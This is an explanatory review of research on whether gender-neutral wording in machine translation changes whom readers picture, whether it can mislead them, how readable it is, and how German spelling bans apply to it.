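The index is useful for checking whether a translation adds a gender, but it doesn't measure what readers imagine. It would give "They are a nurse" the top score even if every reader pictured a woman. Association tests on language models don't measure what readers imagine either, since they test links between words in a model.

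### Why a neutral word can suggest a man

People may use gender-neutral words in a gendered way. In *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022) studied word vectors from more than 630 billion words of web text, mostly in English. They compared 30 words for people in general, such as "person", "somebody" and "humanity", with 36 words for men and 38 for women.

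The general words were closer to the words for men by 0.465 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider a medium-sized difference. Bailey and colleagues found smaller differences in the same direction for 538 words that describe personality (0.286) and 252 verbs for things people do (0.264).

They also found that words for women were closer to stereotypically feminine traits, such as "sympathetic", than to stereotypically masculine ones, such as "outspoken". Words for men were about equally close to both. This suggests that women appear in a narrower range of contexts than men in this text.

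This could explain why a reader who sees "the person" thinks of a man, since the reader has mostly met the word in contexts that also suit men. But the study is about patterns across billions of words of text, and only experiments with readers can show what somebody pictures when reading a particular sentence.

### Choosing a photo of the applicant

In psychology, male bias is the tendency to imagine an unspecified person as a man. This bias in readers parallels the masculine default in translation software. Lindquist, Renström and Gustafsson Sendén (2018), in *Reducing a Male Bias in Language?*, measured it in two experiments, one with 417 people in Sweden, mostly current or former students, and one with 411 people in the United States.

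Participants read a description of someone applying to be an estate agent, an occupation with about equal numbers of women and men in Sweden. The wording used for the applicant varied between groups. Participants then chose which of four photos showed the applicant. Two photos showed typically feminine women and two showed typically masculine men, so without bias, participants should have chosen a man about half the time.

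| Wording | Chose a man (Sweden) | Chose a man (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| "He/she" (Swedish "han/hon") | 50% | 44% |
| New pronoun (Swedish "hen", English "ze") | 56.2% | 49.5% |
| "The applicant" | 67.9% | 62.1% |
| "NN", which stands in for a name | 66.9% | not tested |
| Singular "they" | not tested | 68.4% |

The results for "the applicant", "NN" and "they" were significantly above 50%, while the others were not significantly different from chance. This is discouraging for gender rewriters, which mostly use "they" in English. Lindquist and colleagues speculate that familiar words carry old associations with men, whereas a new pronoun makes readers stop and think.

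However, no group in the experiments read "he". The results show that a male bias remained with "they", but not whether "he" would have produced a larger one. This comparison matters most because a translation system usually has to choose between these two pronouns. It seems very unlikely that only 68% of readers would choose a man after a text that consistently called the applicant "he".

The advantage of new pronouns is also less certain than it looks in the table. The result for "hen" did not differ significantly from 50%, but it did not differ significantly from the result for "the applicant" either. In the American experiment, the gap between "ze" and "they" is large enough to be convincing. But the result for "they" comes from only 95 people, so the true figure could plausibly be between about 59% and 78%.

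### Newer and conflicting results on "they"

The four photos all showed people who looked typically feminine or typically masculine. *Beyond She and He* (Jäggi, Gygax and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on gender-neutral pronouns, describes an experiment that added photos of people who fit neither description. Participants read about scholarship applicants in texts with singular "they", and their choices did not differ significantly from an equal spread across the options.

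This suggests that "they" can be neutral for readers, but it doesn't refute the earlier result. Finding no significant difference doesn't prove that there was no bias, and readers may have different expectations of scholarship applicants and estate agents. The extra photos may also have reminded participants that the applicant didn't have to be a conventional-looking man or woman, a reminder that readers of an ordinary translation don't get.

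In another study that Jäggi and colleagues discuss, readers more often understood "they" as referring to a non-binary person when the text introduced the person with a sentence such as "Alex uses they/them pronouns".

Researchers also disagree about paired forms. *What do they mean?*, a systematic review of research on "they", treats "he or she" as biased towards men, although Lindquist and colleagues found no such bias. According to the final report of Gustafsson Sendén's *The face of "hen"* (2016), a Swedish research project, people who read "he/she" imagined more gender-typical individuals than people who read "hen". A form that helps readers think of women may therefore make them less likely to think of people who don't fit the usual image of a woman or a man.

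### The source can be biased too

All these experiments use an even split between men and women as the ideal. A translation could instead be judged by whether it affects its readers as the original affects its own. *Are Gender-Neutral Pronouns Really Neutral?* (2023) tested two genderless languages, Turkish and Finnish. According to Jäggi and colleagues, participants read a text about a person and chose a matching picture, and in both languages they mostly chose pictures of men. The level of gender equality in the country made no difference.

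A Turkish reader may picture a man on reading "o bir doktor". If an English reader does the same on reading "they are a doctor", the translation has reproduced the original's effect without adding to it. By this standard, neutral wording can succeed as a translation even if it does little to change what readers assume.

Readers may still assume a gender when the wording is neutral, but they can correct that assumption more easily than if the text had stated the gender. A reader who imagines a male doctor after "they" can change the picture when the doctor later mentions being pregnant, whereas after "he" the same detail looks like a contradiction.

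### How fast French readers accept "she"

Readers choosing photos have time to think, and some may guess what the experiment is about. Spinelli, Chevrot and Varnet (2023), in *Neutral is not fair enough*, measured reading speed instead. French psychology students saw a sentence such as "L'élève commençait à réviser" ("The student began to revise"), in which neither "élève" nor the shortened article "l'" shows gender. They then saw a second sentence beginning with "il" ("he") or "elle" ("she") and had to decide as fast as possible whether it was a sensible continuation.

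In the first experiment, 47 students took an average of 1,468 milliseconds to correctly accept a sensible continuation with "il" and 1,594 milliseconds with "elle". They recognised 91% of the sensible continuations with "il" and 84% of those with "elle". The participants apparently had a man in mind more often, and had to adjust when the student they were reading about turned out to be a woman.

The second experiment compared this wording with "un·e élève", which joins the masculine and feminine articles with a dot. Among 70 new students, those who read the neutral version were 181 milliseconds slower with "elle" than with "il". For those who read the double form, the difference was only 21 milliseconds. The double form didn't reliably reduce the gap in correct answers.

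Spinelli and colleagues chose 22 nouns that other students considered about equally typical of men and women. Both versions used the same nouns, so any remaining stereotypes can't explain why the delay almost disappeared with the double form. More likely, French speakers usually encounter words like "élève" with a masculine article when the person's gender is unknown, so they read them as masculine even when the article is hidden.

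The samples were small, and 108 of the 117 students were women. Spinelli and colleagues expect other groups to show a stronger male bias, which is plausible but untested. As in the photo experiments, nobody read a masculine version, so the results can't show how much neutral wording improves on "un étudiant".

### Neutral wording compared with the masculine

Tibblin, Granfeldt and colleagues (2023), in *The male bias can be attenuated in reading*, did include the masculine. They published their plan in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing a favourable analysis afterwards. They analysed answers from 153 French speakers, who read sentences about groups such as neighbours, each followed by a sentence about women or men, and judged whether the second sentence could follow the first. The instructions said that the women or men belonged to the group.

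The table shows the probability that an average participant accepted the continuation, calculated from the published statistical model.

| Wording for the group | Example | Accepted "men" | Accepted "women" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | les voisins | 96% | 78% |
| Neutral | le voisinage | 96% | 91% |
| Full double form | les voisines et voisins | 97% | 98% |
| Contracted double form | les voisin·es | 89% | 97% |

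Masculine forms produced a gap of almost 19 percentage points. Neutral wording removed about three-quarters of this bias, leaving a statistically significant gap of just over 4 points. Full double forms removed the bias completely, while contracted double forms made readers somewhat less willing to accept men.

This is the most useful of the reader experiments for translation, because most systems use the masculine for "the neighbours". It supports neutral wording as an improvement on current practice, although double forms did better for women. But double forms name only women and men, and the experiment didn't test whether readers thought of non-binary people.

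Other French studies have found no remaining bias. Spinelli and colleagues cite one in which people rated journalists in phrases that don't show gender, such as "l'imperturbable journaliste" ("the unflappable journalist"), and the average rating was close to the midpoint. In an earlier study by Tibblin and others, participants estimated the share of women in various occupational groups. Their average estimates were between 49.1% and 50% for every gender-fair form, including neutral wording.

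Spinelli and colleagues suspect that such methods are too coarse or that participants guess their purpose. They may be right, but a delay of an eighth of a second in reaction time shows only that readers had to adjust an assumption, not that the assumption would have influenced a later decision. The two kinds of result are compatible if readers think of a man first but give a balanced answer when they have time.

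The choice of neutral noun may also matter. In another experiment that Spinelli and colleagues describe, French participants who imagined a typical member of a profession described more women when the instructions referred to this member with the grammatically feminine "cette personne" than with the masculine "cet individu". Translations with the Italian "le persone", which is also feminine, might have a similar effect, but nobody appears to have included them in these tests.

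### Using "hen" changes the names people think of

Tavits and Pérez (2019), in *Language influences mass opinion toward gender and LGBT equality*, asked whether pronouns also affect political attitudes. In two experiments, 315 and 1,840 Swedish adults saw a drawing of a person of no obvious gender walking a dog and wrote three sentences about this person using "han" ("he"), "hon" ("she") or "hen". They then invented a first name for somebody thinking of running for office.

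Participants who had written with the neutral pronoun "hen" were less likely to choose a man's name than those who had written with the masculine "han". The published coefficients imply a difference of at most about 14 percentage points in the first experiment and 10 in the larger one. The feminine "hon" had a bigger effect, of up to 18 and 23 points respectively. A feminine pronoun seems to work better than a neutral one if the only aim is to make people think of women.

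Participants who didn't choose a man's name also expressed more favourable views of women in politics and of gay and transgender people. Tavits and Pérez interpret this to mean that the pronoun changes whom people think of, which in turn changes their attitudes. The first effect is well supported because the researchers assigned the pronouns at random. The evidence for the second is weaker because participants chose the names themselves, and people who already want more women in politics are probably more likely to imagine a female candidate.

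In a third experiment, 1,238 adults listed the first names that came to mind when they heard one of the pronouns. For "hen", 32% gave unisex names, 24% men's names and 17% women's names. Unisex names made up 1% for "han" and 0.5% for "hon". Giving some participants just 15 seconds made no clear difference, which suggests they weren't carefully working out an acceptable answer. "Hen" can therefore bring to mind somebody who isn't obviously a man or a woman, at least when people are asked directly about the pronoun.

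Gustafsson Sendén's final report found no strong effects of "hen", positive or negative, over a series of experiments, and concluded that both supporters and opponents had exaggerated its effects. People who had used "hen" in a writing task were more likely to classify ambiguous faces as non-binary, but they still classified most faces as male or female.

These results apply to translation only indirectly. In the first two experiments by Tavits and Pérez, participants had to write with the pronoun, which demands more attention than reading it. Swedish is also unusual in having a new pronoun that almost everyone knows. English "ze" did well in the photo experiment, but fewer than half of the Americans who answered a question about it had heard of it. A translation full of unfamiliar pronouns might affect readers differently from a short job application.

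### Male bias and stereotyping are different effects

Researchers chose estate agents, neighbours and the 22 French nouns because they have no strong gender stereotype, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of the wording. As a result, the experiments mostly measure male bias and provide little evidence on whether neutral wording changes what readers think about people in stereotyped occupations, such as nurses and engineers.

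There is reason to expect neutral wording to have less effect on stereotypes. Tibblin and colleagues describe a 2008 comparison of English, French and German readers. English nouns have no grammatical gender, and the English readers relied on their beliefs about who does a job. The French and German readers relied more on the masculine form of the noun and tended to think of men, even for typically female occupations.

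Neutral wording in French removes the masculine ending, so French readers may start to rely on stereotypes as English readers do. For example, the masculine plural "les infirmiers" ("the nurses") suggests men, which is misleading about a mixed group but works against the stereotype that nurses are women. The neutral "le personnel infirmier" ("the nursing staff") gives no grammatical hint about the nurses' gender, and many readers will presumably imagine women. In this case, neutral wording could reduce male bias while increasing stereotyping.

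The rest of the text may also hint at a person's gender. Dawkins and colleagues found that adverbs such as "gently" influence which gender a translation system chooses. A neutral translation keeps the system from stating its guess, but "gently" is still in the sentence and can lead readers to guess a gender.

### What editing time measures

*What the Harm?*, a study of people correcting machine translations, found that feminine versions needed more time and editing than masculine ones. If a company pays translators for their time or for the number of changes, a text about a woman therefore costs more to correct than the same text about a man. The study found this disparity across several languages, collections of text and types of user.

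Existing automatic measures of bias did not reflect these disparities, so a developer could improve a system's bias score without saving women any work. This is another reason to test translations on people.

The study compared only feminine and masculine corrections, so it can't show whether neutral translations would need less editing. Starting from a neutral draft might make the work more equal, since an editor would have to add the gender for either a feminine or a masculine version. But the masculine version would then take more work than it does now, so the total work could increase. The study also didn't ask what readers pictured. Editing effort doesn't measure stereotyping, because people can correct a masculine default without holding a stereotype, or accept a stereotype and leave the text unchanged.

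### The missing experiment

None of these reader experiments used machine translations. Other studies showed people translated or rewritten text and asked which version they preferred, how fair it seemed or how well a pronoun suited a character. To find out whether neutral translation reduces stereotyping, researchers would have to show people neutral and gendered translations of the same source and measure whom they imagine.

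The test would need jobs that speakers of the target language rate as typically male, typically female or balanced. One group of readers would see the system's ordinary translation, a second would see masculine forms for everyone, and a third would see neutral wording. A fourth could see feminine and masculine versions side by side, as in Google Translate. Another group would read the original as a baseline, because even a Turkish sentence that doesn't mark gender may make readers think of a man.

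The analysis should separate stereotyping from male bias. Suppose m₁ is the share of readers who picture a man for typically male jobs and m₂ is the share for typically female jobs. Two simple measures are

stereotyping = m₁ − m₂

male bias = (m₁ + m₂)/2 − 50%

The following invented results show why both are necessary:

| Translation | m₁ | m₂ | Stereotyping | Male bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He" for doctors, "she" for nurses | 95% | 10% | 85 points | 2.5 points |
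| "He" for everyone | 95% | 85% | 10 points | 40 points |
| "They" for everyone | 80% | 30% | 50 points | 5 points |

In this example, "they" reduces stereotyping compared with a system that follows stereotypes, but increases it compared with one that translates everyone as a man. Many current systems are closer to the second kind. An experiment that reported only one of the measures could make neutral wording look very good or very bad.

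Researchers would also have to choose how to measure whom readers picture. *Can Gender-Fair Language Reduce Gender Stereotyping and Discrimination?*, a literature review, lists methods such as asking people to continue a story, name an example or estimate the share of women in a group, and timing how fast they read. Continuing a story is probably the best main measure for translation, because participants can give the character any name or pronoun, including a non-binary one, and nothing in the task mentions gender. A timed reading task could then show whether participants initially assume the person is a man, even if their stories are balanced by gender.

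The texts should be several sentences long and include real machine output, because clumsy wording could itself draw attention to gender. Having a separate group read carefully edited versions would show how much of any effect comes from neutral wording and how much from writing quality.

Such an experiment would need more participants than most existing ones. If each reader gives one answer, it would need roughly 120 readers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 68% to 50% in the share who picture a man. To detect a fall from 55% to 50%, it would need about 1,600 per version. Collecting several answers from each reader would reduce these numbers, but people who see many sentences about doctors and nurses are more likely to work out what the researchers are testing.

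## Can neutral translations mislead readers?

A critic can agree that software shouldn't guess a doctor's gender and still object to neutral wording. Such a critic wants a translation to carry everything the source says, read naturally and not give authors a style they never chose. Suppose an English politician speaks of "citizens". Many Germans regard the star in "Bürger\*innen" as a political statement, which the politician didn't make. The neutral "die Bevölkerung" ("the population") avoids the star but includes residents who aren't citizens. Dawkins and colleagues, who were disappointed to find so few neutral translations, concede that in languages with grammatical gender, neutral translations can require contrived rewrites and make the text less coherent.

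The masculine "Bürger" is also a choice of style, and some readers would object to it too. No wording will please everyone, so it is more useful to check whether a translation gives readers a false idea of the events, the person or the author.

### One person or several

Rarrick and colleagues give the example of neutralising "She gave her her umbrella" to "They gave them their umbrella". In the original, one person gives another an umbrella that could belong to either of them, so the sentence has two readings. In the neutral version, the giver and the receiver could also each be one person or several, which raises the number of readings to eight (2 × 2 × 2).

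Turkish distinguishes "o" (one person) from "onlar" (several people). A translator who writes "they" for "o" avoids adding a gender but no longer shows that only one person is meant. Because singular and plural "they" are hard to tell apart, Rarrick and colleagues did not test rewrites that started from a neutral translation.

*My pronouns are they/them* (Arnold, Mayo and Dong, 2021) measured how readers interpret such sentences. Participants saw pictures of three characters: Alex, who uses "they", Liz, who uses "she", and Will, who uses "he". Some participants were also told each character's pronouns, while others were given only the names. All then read practice stories that used "they" for Alex alone. In the main task, they read stories such as "Alex went running with Liz. They fell down" and clicked on a picture of Alex or of both people to show who fell. The table gives the share of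 answers that chose Alex alone, with ranges where more than one experiment tested the same kind of story.

| Story | Pronouns stated | Only names given |
|---|---|---|
| Alex alone | 99% | 98% |
| Two people, Alex named first | 37–50% | 11–22% |
| Two people, Alex named second | 30–31% | 1–10% |

Singular "they" caused almost no confusion when the story had one character. When it had two, most readers took "they" to mean both, even if they had just learned that one of the characters, Alex, uses "they". These results cover only the 150 people who had understood "they" as singular in every practice story. They exclude another 33 who had not, so readers in general would probably take "they" to mean Alex alone even less often.

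The answer "both" is reasonable, because the story is ambiguous about how many people fell, and two people who run together may well fall together. But if only one person fell in the source, this translation will make many readers think that two did.

The sentences in the experiment are also harder to understand than much ordinary text. Alex is a specific person who uses "they", whereas neutral translations often use it for somebody of unknown gender, which has been common in English for centuries. Arnold and colleagues cite earlier research in which people understood "they" as quickly as "he" or "she" after words such as "anyone" or "a runner". They also cite a study in which readers took longer to understand "them" after "the mechanic" than after "the cyclist", presumably because they imagined the mechanic as a man. Neutral pronouns may therefore be slightly harder to read in sentences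 about strongly stereotyped jobs, where they are most needed in machine translation.

With enough practice, readers become more likely to interpret "they" as one person. Doubling the practice stories about Alex from four to eight made no difference in Arnold's experiments. Ye and Arnold (2026), in *People Adapt to Personal Singular They Through Exposure*, used 24 stories, in which "they" always meant Alex for one group and always meant two people for the other. In later ambiguous stories, the first group took "they" to mean Alex 53% of the time and the second group 27%. A repeat with students recruited online gave 48% and 29%.

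A reader of a long translation that consistently uses singular "they" may adapt in the same way. But most documents also contain plural "they", and even the group whose practice helped most chose both people about half the time. All the participants knew Alex's pronouns, and nearly all were young students, who are probably more familiar with singular "they" than most readers.

Readers may also fail to notice that they haven't worked out who "they" refers to. *Distinct ERP signatures for singular “they” and gender violations* (2026) discusses an experiment on brain responses to sentences about people such as a stewardess serving a meal. A response linked to difficulty was stronger for "he" and "she" than for "they". One explanation is that a gendered pronoun makes readers look for a particular person, while "they" lets them read on without identifying anyone. If so, a neutral sentence can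 feel easy to read but leave the reader unsure who did what.

The Trans Journalists Association's *Stylebook and Coverage Guide* says that singular "they" is difficult to mistake for the plural unless the sentence is confusingly written. That is fair for human writers, who can rephrase. In the experiments reported in *Gender Competition in the Production of Nonbinary ‘They’* (Arnold, Venkatesh and Vig, 2024), students used pronouns more often when a story had only one character, which suggests that they used names when there was a second. A rewriter that only swaps pronouns can't do this. One that could also replace pronouns with nouns, as in "The host gave the guest an umbrella", would avoid most of the problem.

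### When the reader needs to know the gender

A reader of the original often knows a person's gender from a name, an earlier sentence or the situation, even if the sentence doesn't state it. One Turkish sentence in GATE X-E is about somebody called Beyza who couldn't finish dinner. Most Turkish readers would know that Beyza is typically a woman's name. The neutral translation "Beyza wasn't able to finish their dinner" loses this hint for English readers, and it could also mean that Beyza was eating somebody else's dinner.

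An earlier sentence is better evidence of a person's gender than a name, but a program that translates each sentence separately can't use it. In the 2024 translation competition, 17 of the 28 systems whose developers described their approach worked with whole paragraphs at least some of the time, according to Dawkins and colleagues. A system can also miss gender information within a single sentence, as GPT-4 sometimes did on GATE X-E.

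Neutralising pronouns in a medical file could remove information a doctor needs. Suppose a letter about a male patient says, "He came with his sister. She has had breast cancer." If translation software neutralises the pronouns, this becomes "They came with their sister. They have had breast cancer." A doctor may then record the cancer in the patient's history instead of his family's.

Gender can be the basis of an asylum claim. One translator working on mGeNTE changed "we women" to "people like me". In an asylum statement about the persecution of women, the same change would remove the reason for the claim.

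These examples are hypothetical, and there seem to be no published cases of neutral wording causing such harm. The closest documented case involves singular and plural pronouns. In 2023 the news site Rest of World reported that a US court had rejected a refugee's asylum claim because her written statement didn't match her interview. She had described going through an event alone, but translation software had changed "I" to "we" in the statement. Singular "they" could create the same kind of contradiction, since a reader may think other people were there.

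Defenders of neutral wording can reply that all these examples involve over-neutralisation, which their own rule forbids. If the source doesn't give the gender, a guess is worse than an omission, because a false "she" in a medical file looks as reliable as a true one. This reply is sound in principle, but it assumes that the software has access to the evidence of gender in the source. A system that translates one sentence at a time isn't good enough for files like these, whether it guesses or neutralises, because the evidence may be in another sentence.

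### What "they" suggests about the person and the author

Jäggi and colleagues distinguish three uses of gender-neutral pronouns: for people in general, for a specific non-binary person, and for a specific person whose gender the writer wants to conceal. The writer of an original text may have had no choice of pronoun and nothing to conceal, so a neutral translation adds a fourth use, which looks the same in English as the other three.

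The risk of a false impression depends on the context. Few readers will conclude from "a doctor must keep their records" that the doctor is non-binary. But if a text calls a named doctor "they" and everyone else "he" or "she", readers may infer that the doctor has come out as non-binary, when in fact the software found evidence of everyone's gender except the doctor's.

The opposite error is also possible. According to Jäggi and colleagues, French writers who want to conceal someone's gender are likely to use "une personne" ("a person") and then "elle", which also means "she". The pronoun is feminine only because "personne" is, but a hurried reader could take the person for a woman, and machine translation into English could easily turn "elle" into "she".

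Many transgender people who use "she" or "he" object to being called "they". The Trans Journalists Association considers neutral pronouns inaccurate for someone who uses only masculine or feminine ones. It also calls it disrespectful to write around a person's pronouns, and notes that many non-binary people use "he" or "she". Its advice is for journalists, who can ask people which pronouns they use. Translation software usually can't ask, but the advice shows why "they" isn't a safe choice for everyone.

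In Scientific American's *Actually, We Should Not All Use They/Them Pronouns*, Alex Hanna and three colleagues argue against a proposal to use "they" for everybody as a way to reduce discrimination. Some transgender women have fought for years for official recognition as women, and a universal "they" would take away an everyday sign of that recognition. Some people also avoid "she" for a transgender woman because they don't accept that she is a woman. If software calls her "they", she can't tell whether it lacked information about her gender or had it and didn't use it.

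This is a strong argument against neutralising a known gender, but it doesn't apply when the gender is unknown. A Turkish article about a transgender woman may never mention that she is a woman, since the pronoun "o" doesn't show gender. The translator then has no basis in the text for "she", and guessing "he" would be much worse than using "they". The translator could learn the right pronoun only from somebody who knows her or from an earlier article about her.

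Writers can also have good reasons to leave out a person's gender. The stylebook tells journalists never to reveal that a source is transgender without permission, and notes that some people ask for different pronouns in print than in person, sometimes for safety. For them, neutral wording in the original text may be deliberate, and a translation that adds a gender could expose them.

Readers with strong views may also see a political position in a neutral translation when the author has none, because singular "they" is still controversial when it refers to non-binary people. *What do they mean?* quotes a survey in which 97% of transgender participants accepted non-binary pronouns and 73% of cisgender (not transgender) women accepted "they". Among cisgender men, 39% rejected "they" and 80% rejected neopronouns.

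How likely a neutral translation is to mislead readers depends on the form it uses. "Die Menschen in Rente" ("the people in retirement") is ordinary German that few readers would find political, but readers easily notice the star in "Rentner\*innen". The critics' complaint about style is therefore strongest against visible new forms for people of unknown gender and weakest against neutral wording that readers don't notice. If the source itself uses a visible form, removing it would also change the author's style.

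### Bias behind a neutral pronoun

A neutral pronoun can hide a model's stereotypes without removing them. When a system translates "modest" as "covered" rather than "humble" in describing a woman, neutral wording in the rest of the sentence removes the "she" that might make the reader question the adjective.

Readers also infer gender from descriptions that are supposed to be neutral. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) asked 320 people in the United States how likely physical attributes were to belong to a man, a woman or a non-binary person. The attributes came from people's own writing, language models and novels. Participants rated some as significantly more likely to belong to one gender than another, so a translation that uses "they" can still suggest a man or a woman by how it describes the person.

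Bangla has no gendered pronouns, but Hanna and colleagues report that its speakers still ask extra questions to find out a person's gender and use gendered nouns such as "bandhobi" ("female friend"). Hanna and colleagues compare removing gendered pronouns to treating a symptom and leaving the disease.

Concealment does make it harder for outsiders to find a system's biases. Anyone could spot "he is a doctor" and "she is a nurse" in Google Translate, but it takes a systematic comparison of many translations to discover a pattern in the adjectives. Developers have a simpler test, because they can look at the probabilities behind the pronoun. Suppose a model gives "they" a probability of 0.90 for a doctor, "he" 0.09 and "she" 0.01. It always writes "they", but the share of the gendered probability that goes to "he" is

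0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 90%

The model would almost certainly use "he" if a user asked for a gendered version, so the objection is a good reason to keep testing systems after they start producing neutral translations. It doesn't justify continuing to show readers stereotyped pronouns, because someone reading a single translation usually can't tell that "he" reflects a bias.

### Is neutral wording harder to read?

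The best evidence on readability comes from German, although most of it covers the gender star and other visible forms. Friedrich and Krenz (2025), in *Comprehensibility of gender-fair language in German-language video lectures*, collected results from experiments comparing various forms with the masculine. The effect size d is the difference between the two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. Negative values mean the masculine text was easier to understand. As a rough guide, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

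| Form | Results | Range of d | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral nouns, such as "Lehrkräfte" ("teaching staff") | 3 | −0.21 to 0.22 | none |
| Both genders in full | 6 | −0.27 to 0.19 | none |
| Slash, as in "Lehrer/innen" | 3 | −0.72 to −0.59 | 2 |
| Gender star, plural | 4 | −0.49 to 0.38 | 1 |
| Gender star, singular | 3 | −1.16 to −0.56 | 3 |

Neutral nouns did well, with small differences in both directions. Three results are too few to rule out a small disadvantage, but they don't support the claim that neutral wording makes German hard to understand. The singular gender star, by comparison, does make text harder to understand.

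*The Influence of the Gender Asterisk (“Gendersternchen”) on Comprehensibility and Interest* (Friedrich, Drößler and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments comparing German texts written with gender stars to masculine versions. In the first, 159 people read instructions for a board game, in which 17 of the 20 changed words were plurals such as "Spieler\*innen" ("players"). They rated the version with stars slightly easier to understand than the masculine one, at 3.63 against 3.25 out of 5. In the second, 127 people read the rules of the contact sport kabaddi, which had 31 singular forms, such as "die\*den sogenannte\*n Raider\*in" ("the so-called raider"). They rated the version with stars harder to understand, at 3.46 against 3.98 for the masculine one.

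The two texts also differed in subject and in the number of changed words, so the singular forms may not be the only cause. The researchers replaced the masculine forms mechanically, which a careful writer would not do. That makes the result more relevant to translation software, since a simple rewriting program works in much the same way.

Friedrich and Krenz showed 272 people a video lecture that used either masculine forms or gender stars, which appeared on the slides and which the speaker marked with a short pause. Viewers rated the gender-fair version about 0.14 points less comprehensible on a five-point scale, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The speaker's pace may have influenced the ratings, because the masculine version lasted two minutes longer despite having the same number of words.

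Nearly all the viewers had university entrance qualifications. *How to make a difference* (2023) tested the gender star on adults with and without an academic background and found no significant loss of comprehensibility.

Gender-fair wording seems to get easier to read with familiarity. Friedrich and Krenz describe two eye-tracking experiments in which people read gender-fair passages more slowly at first but soon read them as fast as masculine ones. Jäggi and colleagues report something similar for the Swedish pronoun "hen", which slightly slows the reading of the next few words but doesn't seem to impair comprehension.

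These studies mostly measure how easy a text feels, though, rather than whether readers understood the facts. A reader could give "They gave them their umbrella" the top score for simplicity and still be wrong about how many people were involved. None of the studies used machine translations either, and their neutral texts were probably less clumsy than much machine output.

### What the German bans forbid

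Several German states have restricted gender-fair spelling. Saxony ruled out the star and similar signs in its schools in 2021. A Bavarian ban that took effect in April 2024 covers state authorities and official writing by schools and universities. It applies to signs inside a word, as in "Bürger\*innen", "Bürger:innen" and "Bürger\_innen".

The Bavarian ban doesn't apply to neutral wording. An official may still write "Studierende" ("those who study") or "Bürgerinnen und Bürger" ("female and male citizens"). A translation system that writes "Menschen in Rente" therefore complies, but a Bavarian ministry would need a different setting if the system writes "Rentner\*innen". Private individuals, companies and newspapers may spell as they like.

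The Council for German Orthography, which maintains the official spelling rules, decided in 2023 that signs such as the gender star aren't part of the core of German orthography, but it reaffirmed that writers should address everyone in a gender-fair way. The Swiss Federal Chancellery doesn't allow the star in the federal authorities' German texts, although the authorities have a legal duty to pay attention to gender-fair wording. German law recognises "diverse" as a third gender category, as Friedrich, Drößler and colleagues point out, so a state can recognise non-binary people and still forbid its staff the spelling that many writers use to include them.

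A ban on the gender star can conflict with the principle that a translation should convey everything in the source. If an Italian association uses the schwa to include non-binary people, a translator working for a Bavarian authority can't represent it with a star. The translator could use neutral wording, which hides the author's choice, or explain the choice.

### Telling readers what the source leaves open

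A note can give readers the information that neutral wording leaves out. For "They are a doctor", it could read, "The original refers to one person and does not give their gender." This makes clear that "they" is singular and that readers shouldn't infer from it that the doctor is non-binary or that the author chose inclusive language. Google's paired translations and Fairslator's questions already alert the user to the ambiguity, but people who later read the finished text don't see them.

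Nobody appears to have tested such a note on readers of machine translation. The nearest evidence is the experiment by Arnold and colleagues, in which one sentence stating Alex's pronouns raised the share of singular answers by an average of 25 percentage points in the stories with two people. That is a large effect, but at least half the answers were still plural, so a note can't replace clear wording. In sentences about two or more people, the software should also repeat a noun or name wherever "they" would be ambiguous.

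In medical and legal files, a separate record for each person would be safer than one general note. It could show whether and where the source states the person's gender, and whether the evidence is a pronoun, a noun or only a first name. A doctor or judge could then check the evidence, and the translation could stay readable.

A test of these remedies should ask readers factual questions, such as how many people fell and whether the original gave the doctor's gender, not just whether the text was easy to read. It should compare neutral translations with a note, neutral translations without one, and an ordinary translation with a guessed "he". Its readers should include non-binary people, because a badly worded note could single them out. The Trans Journalists Association sees no reason to explain "they" when a person has provided their pronouns, so the note should appear only when the software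 chose "they" for lack of information.
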